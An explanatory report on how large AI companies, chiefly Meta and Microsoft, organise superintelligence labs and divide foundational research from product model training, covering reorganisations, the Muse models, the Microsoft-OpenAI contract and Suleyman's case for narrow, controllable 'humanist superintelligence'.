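# Superintelligence research groups in large AI companies: how they divide long-term research from product models, and what this means for safety research

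## What is a superintelligence lab, and why do large companies have one?

A superintelligence lab is a research group whose stated aim is to build artificial intelligence that would outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Some are start-ups with no other business, and others are divisions of very large companies. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in June 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team inside its Microsoft AI division (MAI) that November. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has a similar goal but usually calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental work. As of late 2026, the companies still describe superintelligence as something in the future. Meanwhile, the same groups train the models behind the companies' chatbots, search pages and assistants.

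Large companies set up superintelligence labs for different reasons. Meta was trying to catch up. Its Llama language models had done well in 2023 and 2024, but Llama 4 flopped in April 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*). Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put all the company's AI teams under Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and told staff that Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* lists his reasons, which mostly concern Meta's size: cash for computing power, a record of shipping products to billions of people, hardware such as smart glasses, and a company structure that permits large gambles.

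Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to bar Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research or training models above a set size, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Once those limits were lifted, Microsoft could start to build for itself what it had been getting from OpenAI. Google's motive is more defensive. Chatbots answer questions that people used to type into a search box, and The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) describes staying at the front of the field as existential for the company.

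### From research idea to product

A new language model starts as a set of ideas for changing the last one, such as a different network design or a cleaner mix of training text. Researchers try each idea on small models first, because a small run takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of a full one, and then check whether the gain holds as the model grows. Many ideas fail at this point. These trials draw on experiment compute, the field's term for the computing power a company uses for research and trial runs rather than for final training runs or serving users.

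Ideas that survive go into pre-training, a very large run, often months long on many thousands of chips, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but follows instructions badly. To fix that, staff train it further in post-training, using example answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and computer-marked tasks such as mathematics and programming. Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, in practice starting before post-training is over, and someone decides whether to release the model. Product teams then connect it to a chatbot or a search page and balance quality against speed and cost. What they learn from users informs the next round of post-training.

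Foundational research is work on new methods or understanding with no product or release date attached. By that definition, it ends during the small experiments, when someone picks an idea for a particular model that the company plans to release. Everything after that is product-oriented model development, even when the people doing it have research titles and publish papers. The line is blurry because one experiment can serve both a paper and next month's training run, and post-training has many open scientific questions. For example, in Microsoft's announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) invites applications in pre-training, post-training, multimodal work (models that handle images and sound as well as text), infrastructure and products, but does not list research separately.

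The line between research and product work used to be easier to see. Fifteen years ago a company trained one model to translate, another to tag photographs and another to rank advertisements, each small enough for a product team to own. A research lab could publish a method and leave the product team to rebuild it. Large language models changed this, because one pre-trained model can do all of those jobs, and training it costs so much that even a rich company can afford few of the largest runs. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the same Gemini models now serve Google's search features and an app with more than 950 million monthly users. Researchers need these models too, since some of the behaviour they want to study appears only in the most capable systems.

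Choosing what to do with the next big training run is both a research decision and a product decision, and people inside a company can want different things from it. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* relays New York Times reporting on a disagreement at Meta over the same models. The head of MSL wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while two long-serving executives wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products that people would use.

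### The older labs and the new groups

For about thirty years, large technology companies mostly kept research in separate labs. Microsoft founded Microsoft Research in 1991, Google started Google Brain in 2011, and Facebook opened FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research) in 2013. Google also bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. Staff published freely and chose many of their own problems, and product divisions used what they found useful. This arrangement produced a great deal of science, but it could leave a company slow to profit from its own discoveries. Google engineers helped to develop the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, but OpenAI brought it to market first. Google responded in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its research teams in California.

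Since then, groups with the end goal in their name or mission have multiplied, and many of them are outside the large companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs" (independent research start-ups) founded over two years with a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. One recent arrival is Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who helped to create DeepMind's game-playing systems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver regards language models as limited because they learn from human knowledge, and prefers systems that learn by trial and error. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that investors valued the start-up at $5 billion by September 2026.

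| Group | Formed | Leader | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (merged lab) | 2023 | Demis Hassabis; Koray Kavukcuoglu since August 2026 | AGI | The Straits Times; Pichai and Hassabis |
| OpenAI, Superalignment team (since dissolved) | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Control of AI much smarter than people | Goldman and Kahn, on Sutskever's role |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Singh |
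| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Alexandr Wang | "personal superintelligence for everyone" | Goldman; eWeek |
| MAI Superintelligence Team | November 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman | "humanist superintelligence" | Goldman and Kahn |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 (registered) | David Silver | A superintelligence that learns endlessly from its own experience | The Decoder |

Some superintelligence labs were built mostly from existing teams. Meta's group combined FAIR, the Llama team and the product team, and added one new lab. It also took over work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2.

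### Four ways to arrange the work

FAIR before 2025 is a good example of a separate research lab. According to The American Bazaar, its staff were almost as independent as academics, and relatively little of their work reached Meta's AI product teams. Goldman adds that FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and that its founder, Yann LeCun, avoided even the term AGI. Such a lab is attractive because no product launch depends on it, but this also makes it vulnerable when budgets tighten, since few people elsewhere in the company would miss it in the next quarter.

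Google DeepMind is a single merged lab, and since August 2026 one executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has overseen Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. A merger removes the handover between a lab and a product division, which can cause delays, but delays seem to have continued at Google. Three years after the merger, The Straits Times reported criticism that Google turned research into commercial progress too slowly, especially in AI coding, and the flagship version of its latest model was months late. These delays could have many causes besides the lab's structure.

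In the summer of 2025, Meta adopted a structure in which a research lab supplies work to a core training team, a small group that designs and runs the company's largest training runs. JawaPos' *Zuckerberg Bertaruh Miliar Dolar AS pada Alexandr Wang* (2026) describes this team, TBD Lab, as a closed unit of about 100 researchers under Alexandr Wang. The research lab, FAIR, kept its longer-term projects and basic science, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence*, but Wang also asked it to be an "innovation engine" that passes its research directly to TBD Lab. Whether this arrangement helps foundational research probably depends on how far ahead TBD Lab is planning.

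Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, does only research and plans to release no product before superintelligence itself. It has reportedly raised $8 billion on that plan. Its researchers don't have to compete with a product team for chips, but its investors must wait for a return without sales figures to judge its progress by. Companies like this matter to large ones mainly because they compete for staff. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to start a company, said on a podcast that the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible at a business as commercial as OpenAI, though he was also promoting his new company.

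### What the companies mean by superintelligence

Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, notes that superintelligence has no agreed formal definition, but describes it as an intelligence that vastly surpasses human abilities in virtually all domains, including scientific creativity and social skills. Goldman and Kahn use a different threshold, systems potentially wiser than all of humanity combined. A machine could meet the first definition but not the second if it outperformed every expert in that expert's own subject but fell short of what eight billion people can do together.

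The companies' own phrases mostly don't specify how capable a superintelligence must be. Meta's "personal superintelligence for everyone" describes who gets it. When Zuckerberg presented the idea in an Instagram video in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he spoke of "glimpses of AI systems improving themselves" but set no threshold for their ability. Microsoft's phrase, humanist superintelligence, describes how a system behaves. Suleyman defines it as advanced AI that stays controllable, aligned (meaning it does what people intend) and in the service of humanity. Read literally, this definition might include a well-behaved system of quite ordinary ability.

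OpenAI has come closest to a scale. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, superintelligence is a matter of degree, and the company proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words or word-pieces w₁ to w_N, it is

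exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better.

Companies and governments have added further meanings. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft equated AGI with AI that can create $100 billion in profits. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that the new word "sounds much better", according to MeriTalk's *White House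 Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

Critics understandably call "superintelligence" a marketing term. Goldman and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was "better marketing than science", and the technology commentator M.G. Siegler argues more broadly that all such terms are marketing unless they have concrete definitions. *'It's missing something'* (2025) quotes an academic who said the marketing was aimed at talent and investors. There is decent evidence for the claim about talent. Goldman observed in June 2025 that pursuing superintelligence had become a common way for AI companies to attract staff, when Meta was reportedly offering dozens of researchers packages of seven to nine figures.

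Suleyman answered by pointing to spending on chips and a team culture aimed at the "absolute frontier" of research, though he conceded that Microsoft would need several years to get fully onto that path. He declined to say how many chips the team had, so outsiders could not check much of this. Wang answered that superintelligence is close. After an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, that company's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Wang argued that AI no longer lacks the raw intelligence to outperform people in every field. He thinks it mostly lacks technical setup, context and specialist know-how, as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports.

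Wang's argument seriously weakens one version of the objection. The academic who complained of marketing also said, in August 2025, that AI was "nowhere near" superintelligence, and a proof of a problem open for 167 years makes that claim much harder to defend. But the argument doesn't answer the complaint about names, because even if superintelligence were a year away, a group called a superintelligence lab could still spend most of its week tuning an assistant for Instagram. OpenAI's proposal comes closer to meeting Siegler's demand for something concrete, because anyone with access to a model and an agreed set of texts can compute the model's perplexity. But OpenAI has not said what perplexity a model would need to reach to count as superintelligent.

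## How does Meta divide research, model training and products?

Meta now organises its AI work around TBD Lab. FAIR is supposed to supply the lab with research, a product group under Nat Friedman builds the models into apps, and several thousand engineers in a separate organisation write training tasks and tools. Little of this existed in spring 2025. Mark Zuckerberg and his executives created it in about a year through several reorganisations, most of which tried to fix a problem the previous one had left unresolved.

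### Llama 4 and the teams that built it

Before June 2025, Meta kept research well apart from model-building. FAIR did the research, and a division called GenAI built the Llama models. Glover (2025) reports in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* that a team called AGI Foundations came out of GenAI in May 2025, a month after Llama 4 flopped, to continue developing Llama. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led it, and Connor Hayes ran a separate group for AI products. Executives soon criticised AGI Foundations over Llama 4, although the model came out before the team existed. Presumably they were unhappy with the people and methods the team had inherited.

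A Meta insider told the newsletter Big Technology that by the time of Llama 4, Meta had none of the "pathfinding" that other labs still had going, meaning exploratory work on techniques the next model might need. According to the insider, Meta therefore fell behind on reasoning, in which a model learns to work through a problem in steps before answering, and on mixture of experts, a network design that reduces the computation needed to run a very large model by using only some parts of it for each word.

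FAIR, Meta's famous research lab, did plenty of exploratory research, but apparently too little of it addressed questions that the Llama team needed answered. The insider also praised the new leadership in the same interview, so the criticism of the previous leadership may be too harsh. Still, the account fits what others have said about FAIR's distance from Meta's products, and it suggests that Meta's trouble came at least partly from the separation between its teams.

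### Wang's memo and the June 2025 merger

Zuckerberg began asking for outside advice in April 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells an account that Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang later gave on a podcast. Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, spoke with Zuckerberg for about 44 minutes. Two days later, he sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. His first principle was "talent density", meaning that a lab does not need many people and that their quality matters much more than their number. His second was a willingness to start from scratch.

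Talent density probably suits model training better than most engineering. A very large training run depends on many linked choices about data, network design and hardware, and one bad choice can waste months of computing time. A small group can keep track of most of those choices and change plans quickly.

Fortune (2025) cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that, past a certain point, adding more high performers made results worse. This is weak evidence about Meta, because the effect was small and financial analysts compete for personal standing in a way that people on a shared training run may not.

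Zuckerberg took the advice. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he explains that Meta was not on course to reach the frontier, so he decided to "take a step back and build a new lab". In a memo of 30 June 2025, he created MSL and made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. Goldman reported that he also brought in Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, to lead MSL with Wang and to head products and applied research. Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

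Wang was an unusual choice. He is not a computer scientist and had never run the training of a leading model, as reported in Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg hired him mainly for his ability to recruit, set priorities and change direction when the results called for it.

The merger put research, model-building and products into one division, which formally ended their separation. But it left Meta with two groups building models, because AGI Foundations was still responsible for Llama while the new lab was responsible for the next generation of models. It was also somewhat unclear where Wang's authority ended and Friedman's began.

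### August 2025: four groups under Wang

Within two months, Wang settled both questions in a memo dividing MSL into four groups. The Information, which first reported the plan, counted it as the fourth restructuring of Meta's AI work in six months.

| Group | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Trains and scales up Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Longer-term research, and ideas for TBD Lab |
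| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Builds models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Runs the chips and data centres that the other groups need |

All of these people now reported to Wang, including Friedman, who had arrived as his partner. The only senior figure Glover found whom the memo did not place under Wang was Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and had become MSL's chief scientist. Zhao's appointment probably displeased some people at FAIR, because it gave a newcomer from OpenAI a wider title than LeCun, who had founded the lab and was still its chief scientist.

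Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations. Its members went to the product, infrastructure and research groups, and Glover noticed that the memo did not list TBD Lab as a destination. So the people who had worked on Llama would, as a group, no longer train Meta's most important model. The new team also dropped Behemoth, the large model Meta had been building before they arrived, and started again, a literal application of the second principle in Wang's April memo.

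Wang admitted to staff that reorganisations disrupt people's work, but said that getting the structure right would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Outlook Business described the plan as an attempt to separate foundational research, products and infrastructure more clearly. Around the same time, Meta froze hiring into MSL, and for a while nobody could join from outside or transfer internally without Wang's personal approval.

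Analysts told Fortune (2025) that shareholders wanted what Meta had always promised them, products that hold people's attention and sell more advertising, and that superintelligent models would be just a means to that. This put some pressure on the new structure from the start. Investors could connect the work of three of the four groups to a product within a year or so, but they could do the same for FAIR only if its research went into TBD Lab's models.

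### How FAIR's ideas were to reach a training run

Suppose a FAIR researcher finds a way to reach the same accuracy with a third less training text. Before August 2025, she would probably have published it, and the Llama team might or might not have used it. Under the new plan, she would take it to TBD Lab, where staff would repeat the test on bigger models and with their own data. If the gain held, TBD Lab would use the method in its next large training run.

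This could work well for a method that improves the kind of model TBD Lab already trains, but much less well for an idea that needs a different kind. If a new design would need two years of work to beat the current one, TBD Lab has no training run to put it in and little reason to spend computing time on it. A researcher who wants to be useful to TBD Lab will therefore choose problems whose solutions could improve its current kind of model.

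The reporting lines probably made the pull stronger. Wang ran TBD Lab, which was to use FAIR's research, and also managed the people who ran FAIR. That should help ideas move between the two groups, because he could order TBD Lab to try something and FAIR to help. But if TBD Lab needed twenty more people to finish a late model, nobody between FAIR and Zuckerberg was responsible for refusing to take them from FAIR.

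FAIR also kept its longer-term work, and how it divided its time between that and TBD Lab's requests matters more than how the memo described the two duties. Nobody outside Meta seems to have good figures on this. Many FAIR scientists may have carried on much as before, or they may have done long-term work only when TBD Lab had no requests.

### The October cuts and LeCun's departure

In August 2025, a person familiar with the reorganisation said it involved no layoffs. In October, Meta cut roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

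That extends the talent density argument to the groups around the core. The argument is reasonable for a slow organisation but less convincing for a research lab, where a scientist working alone on an unfashionable question creates few meetings for other people. The cuts also showed Meta's priorities, because they spared the team training the next model but not the lab with the long-term projects.

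LeCun left in November 2025 to start his own company, probably for several reasons. According to NDTV, he quit rather than report to Wang. That may well have been one reason, but the August memo had already put him under Wang, and he stayed for about three more months, through the job cuts. He had also long disagreed with the industry's main approach, and by then Meta had built nearly everything around it.

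Rob Fergus, who had returned to Meta from Google DeepMind that spring, stayed on as head of FAIR and still had the job in June 2026. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that when Meta recruited the three founders of a security start-up that month, Sanmi Koyejo was due to report to Fergus and the other two to Friedman. FAIR has the double remit that Wang gave it in August 2025. Koyejo's planned position there suggests that Meta also saw FAIR as a place for some safety and security research.

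### March 2026: a second organisation outside MSL

In March 2026, Maher Saba, a vice president in the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, announced a new applied AI engineering organisation. It would work closely with MSL but be separate from it, and Saba would report to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* describes two teams, one for interfaces and tools and the other for tasks, data collection and evaluations, with up to 50 employees per manager.

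Saba argued that good models need solid internal tools and a steady supply of good data, as well as researchers and computing power. He wanted to take models that were "already quite good" and make them market-leading through reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance*.

Reinforcement learning helps explain why this takes so many people. To teach a model to program, an engineer writes a problem along with tests that a correct solution must pass. The model makes many attempts, a computer tests them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model soon stops learning from problems it always or never solves, so the lab constantly needs new ones of about the right difficulty. Saba called the whole arrangement a "data engine".

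Saba first asked for volunteers to join the new AI tooling team. A month later he told staff that joining was no longer optional, because Meta was moving its strongest engineers there. The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* also reports his larger aim, which was for AI agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products, with people overseeing them. In May, shortly before planned layoffs of roughly 8,000, Meta told about 7,000 employees that they would move into four new AI organisations, according to Daily Tribune's *Zuckerberg pivots Meta deeper amid job cuts* (2026).

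The transfers were unpopular. By June the applied AI unit had about 6,500 people, and many of them called themselves draftees. NewsGhana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes engineers who spent their days writing coding puzzles and found the work soul-crushing. Someone interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting to swear at a senior executive. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against a system that logged their clicks and keystrokes for AI training.

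In a leaked recording, Zuckerberg defended using Meta's own engineers to produce training data, arguing that their data would be better than that of outside contractors. He may be right about the data, because an internal note had explained that Meta's models still could not match people at technical tasks such as writing software, and experienced engineers are a good source of hard, realistic examples. But he also conceded in a memo that Meta had "made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that even Bosworth, whose own organisation contained the unit, called the reorganisation "atrocious".

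These changes affected the division of labour more than the name "applied AI" suggests. A model acquires most of its useful skills in post-training, and from March 2026 much of the material for that stage came from people who did not report to Wang. In January, Meta had also created Meta Compute to plan how the company obtains and allocates computing capacity over the long term. Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Infrastructure Chief Santosh Janardhan To Reportedly Step Down In 2027* names its three leaders, and Wang is not one of them. The division he led in August 2025 had looked nearly self-contained, but by the following spring he depended on colleagues for much of what went into a model.

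### Catching up with rivals, or building for Meta's own apps

Bosworth's new role mattered more because he and Wang had reportedly disagreed about what the models were for. Bosworth and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wanted to build on Facebook and Instagram data, while Wang wanted to catch up with rivals first.

There are good arguments both for catching up on general models first and for concentrating on personal data. An assistant built on a weak model will disappoint people however much it knows about them, and a strong general model improves every product at once. But several companies can train a strong general model, while only Meta has Facebook and Instagram. If Meta spent years and a great deal of money matching its rivals, it might still offer little that people couldn't get elsewhere. Much depends on whether a better general model or better use of personal data would improve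 an assistant more, and in early 2026 Meta had not yet released the models that would help to answer this.

NDTV reported in March that Zuckerberg seemed to be reducing Wang's influence. It said Wang had directly controlled engineering teams, data pipelines and oversight of two planned models, Avocado and Mango, and that some of his researchers now reported to other executives. It also said Wang had complained to colleagues that Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on the AI work was suffocating. Unnamed sources at Meta denied that Wang's role had shrunk, and told NDTV that the applied AI organisation was meant to strengthen the superintelligence effort and was unrelated to any scaling back.

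The denial is about motive, so it could be true even if Wang did lose some control. Meta plainly wanted more and better training data, but it gave that work to Bosworth rather than MSL, even though Wang had built Scale AI's business on preparing such data. That looks like at least a limit on his authority. But later events weigh against the stronger claims that Wang was on his way out or had become a figurehead. He spoke for Meta at its largest model launch in October 2026, and ETV Bharat still described him as the leader of MSL in late November.

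Zuckerberg's involvement makes the organisation chart a less reliable guide to how Meta divides the work. The insider who spoke to Big Technology described his involvement as a benefit, because after Llama 4 he had concentrated on getting the AI teams the computing power and researchers they needed. A chief executive who does this is also likely to have opinions about how the teams use those resources.

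By October the dispute had ended, with the two positions more or less merged. In a post that month, which appears in The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*, Wang wrote that MSL's research process starts with evaluations, the tests a lab uses to measure a model. His team had built its own set, the Personal Superintelligence Index, to test for what makes a model useful as a personal agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. He called usefulness to real people "the whole point" of building frontier models.

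That is close to what Bosworth and Cox had reportedly wanted, though it comes from the man who had reportedly wanted only to catch up. It also affects research, because a team that starts from a test of personal agents will tend to choose methods that raise scores on that test. By the definition used here, this is product-oriented development from the start, even when the methods are new and difficult.

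### The Muse models

Meta replaced Llama with a family of models called Muse, beginning with Muse Spark. It released the Muse app, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, after a months-long delay that Wang attributes to safety. Witman reports that it became the most popular free app in Apple's store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026).

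Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on tests of personal and professional agents, memory and coding. Two of the abilities it highlights are plainly meant for the app. One is remembering facts about a user across conversations and recalling them when relevant. The other is persisting with a long task by trying new approaches when something fails, while checking with the user before important steps.

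The announcement also includes an experiment relevant to the dispute over catching up. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on one set of tasks that its staff had focused on in post-training and a second set that they had not. It varied how long each model worked before answering. Both models did better on the second set when they worked longer. But at a given score on the first set, Muse Wonder Full did better on the second than the trend for Muse Spark would predict.

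Meta's explanation is that the new models have larger and stronger base models from pre-training, and that skills taught in post-training carry over more widely when the base is stronger. If so, this supports Wang's side of the earlier argument. Meta can't write a training task for every errand a user might think of, so a personal agent needs broad ability as well as practice, and thousands of engineers writing puzzles will not fully make up for a weak base. The comparison is decent evidence for Meta's explanation but doesn't settle it, because it involves only two models, which probably differ in more ways than the size of the base.

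Meta dates its overhaul to fourteen months before Muse Wonder, which would be August 2025, the month of the split into four groups. In that time it went from an embarrassing release to a model it could present as a rival to ChatGPT and Claude. In August 2025 Glover had contrasted Meta's four overhauls in six months with its competitors' stability, and wondered whether the reshuffling would put the company ahead. That was a sensible worry, but the reorganisations did not stop Meta from producing a strong model.

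It is much harder to say that the structure caused the recovery. In the same fourteen months, Meta hired dozens of researchers from its rivals, abandoned its old model, started using a gigawatt-scale data centre, nearly doubled its capital spending and moved thousands of engineers into producing training data. Any of these changes might have led to a recovery under the old Llama team too. The structure also kept changing, so it isn't obvious which version deserves credit. For example, the applied AI organisation had existed for only seven months when Muse Wonder came out, and for part of that time much of its staff was close to revolt.

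We can infer even less about FAIR from the recovery. Meta credits Muse Wonder to "the work of teams across Meta", so FAIR's research may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. We could judge Wang's plan far better than benchmark scores allow if we knew which methods in the Muse models began at FAIR and how long they took to reach a training run. It would also help to know whether TBD Lab now does its own pathfinding. A core team can probably explore a few months ahead by itself, and if TBD Lab does, Meta could have fixed the weakness behind Llama 4 without much help from its long-term researchers.

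The people training the models have had little time for slow work. At the end of 2025 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly told Wang in private that the next model had to be good, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Success has since created more work for them. Wang told Griffin that MSL had begun work on larger models, but Muse Wonder costs more to run than Muse Spark, so the lab is also developing specialised versions cheap enough to serve to billions of people.

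The core team, TBD Lab, is still small. Exame estimates that it has fewer than 200 people, and probably closer to 100, but notes that it relies on far more engineers, infrastructure staff and product developers. The applied AI unit that supports it had about 6,500 people in June, or roughly 30 to 65 for each person in the core team. TBD Lab fits Wang's principle that a lab doesn't need many people, but Meta as a whole has assigned one of the larger workforces at any company to improving AI models.

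Each departure also matters more on a small team. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, left TBD Lab in September 2026 after delaying his exit until Meta had launched Muse (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). His reasons are unclear. The Virtue AI team, the security specialists hired in June, were gone by early October (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Meta can still recruit prominent researchers, such as Luke Metz, who was reported in August to have joined MSL (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). But Metz had rejoined OpenAI only earlier that year, after working at the start-up Thinking Machines, where Tulloch had also worked before Meta. Researchers who move this often may stay for only one or two big training runs, and probably few of them would choose projects that need five years.

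## How does Microsoft divide the work?

In March 2026, Microsoft separated its models from its consumer AI products, which it had brought together in 2024. Meta had moved in roughly the opposite direction in 2025, when it put its models and AI products under one division. Three parts of Microsoft now share the work. Microsoft Research does long-term research. The superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI (MAI) trains the company's own models. The Copilot groups develop Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as a consumer app and as part of office programs such as Excel and Outlook.

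However, most of Copilot's traffic still goes to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the superintelligence team has to offer the Copilot groups something better or cheaper than what these partners already sell them. This probably affects the team's choice of work more than its name does.

### The contract with OpenAI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, created Microsoft AI (MAI) in March 2024 mainly to make products. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), he urged staff to build "world-class AI products, like Copilot". Suleyman brought most of the team from Inflection, the start-up he had co-founded after DeepMind. Bowden reported in *DeepMind co-founder joins Microsoft to lead Copilot development* that the Bing search engine and the Edge browser also moved under him.

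MAI's remit included research, but the OpenAI contract's ban on AGI research and its cap on model size limited what the division could do. Goldman and Kahn report that the companies measured the cap in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. A common rule of thumb for the computation C in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words or word-pieces it trains on. With C fixed, a lab that wants to double the size of its model has to halve the training text. Models generally improve with both, so a cap on C limits their ability fairly directly. Better methods can get more out of the same computation, but only up to a point.

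Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. MAI worked on smaller language models and on image and voice systems instead. It showed its first large models in August 2025, and they fell short of the competition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed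 AGI, whichever came first.

These terms gave MAI a few years to learn from OpenAI and a good reason to develop its own methods, which would have no cap or expiry date. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had the best of both. In an interview that Gizmodo quotes, he described the contract as the end of 15 to 18 months spent re-establishing the relationship.

The companies changed the deal again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison (2026) took the payment terms to mean that the clause tying the contract to AGI no longer applied. That is a sensible reading of those terms, but it's less clear what happened to the compute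 thresholds, which also depended on someone declaring AGI. Now that the licence isn't exclusive, Microsoft's competitors can offer the same OpenAI models, so Microsoft has more to gain from having good models of its own.

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman announced the superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI published the new terms. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist, and other senior people in MAI joined too. Suleyman told Axios that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities" and that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). He also kept his product duties, which included helping to shape Copilot, Edge, Bing and Microsoft's advertising, according to Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence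 team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025).

The team's doctrine comes from *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay that Suleyman (2025) published the same day. It starts from the problem of controlling a system that keeps getting smarter than the people who built it. Every developer would have to contain and align such a system continually, and Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they would do it. He therefore proposes building systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific" instead, with real limits on how far they can act alone and with people always in control. He thinks a set of narrow superintelligences, one for medicine and another for energy, should be easier to contain than one general system. If he is right, society could have many of the benefits of superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment for general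 systems.

His main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that scored 85 per cent on a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He puts the best human doctors at about 20 per cent on the same cases. This impressive result doesn't support the argument for narrow systems very well, because MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, meaning software that leads existing general language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Much of its performance comes from those models' broad ability. A company that wants the best medical system may therefore need a very capable general model first, and would then have to control that model as well.

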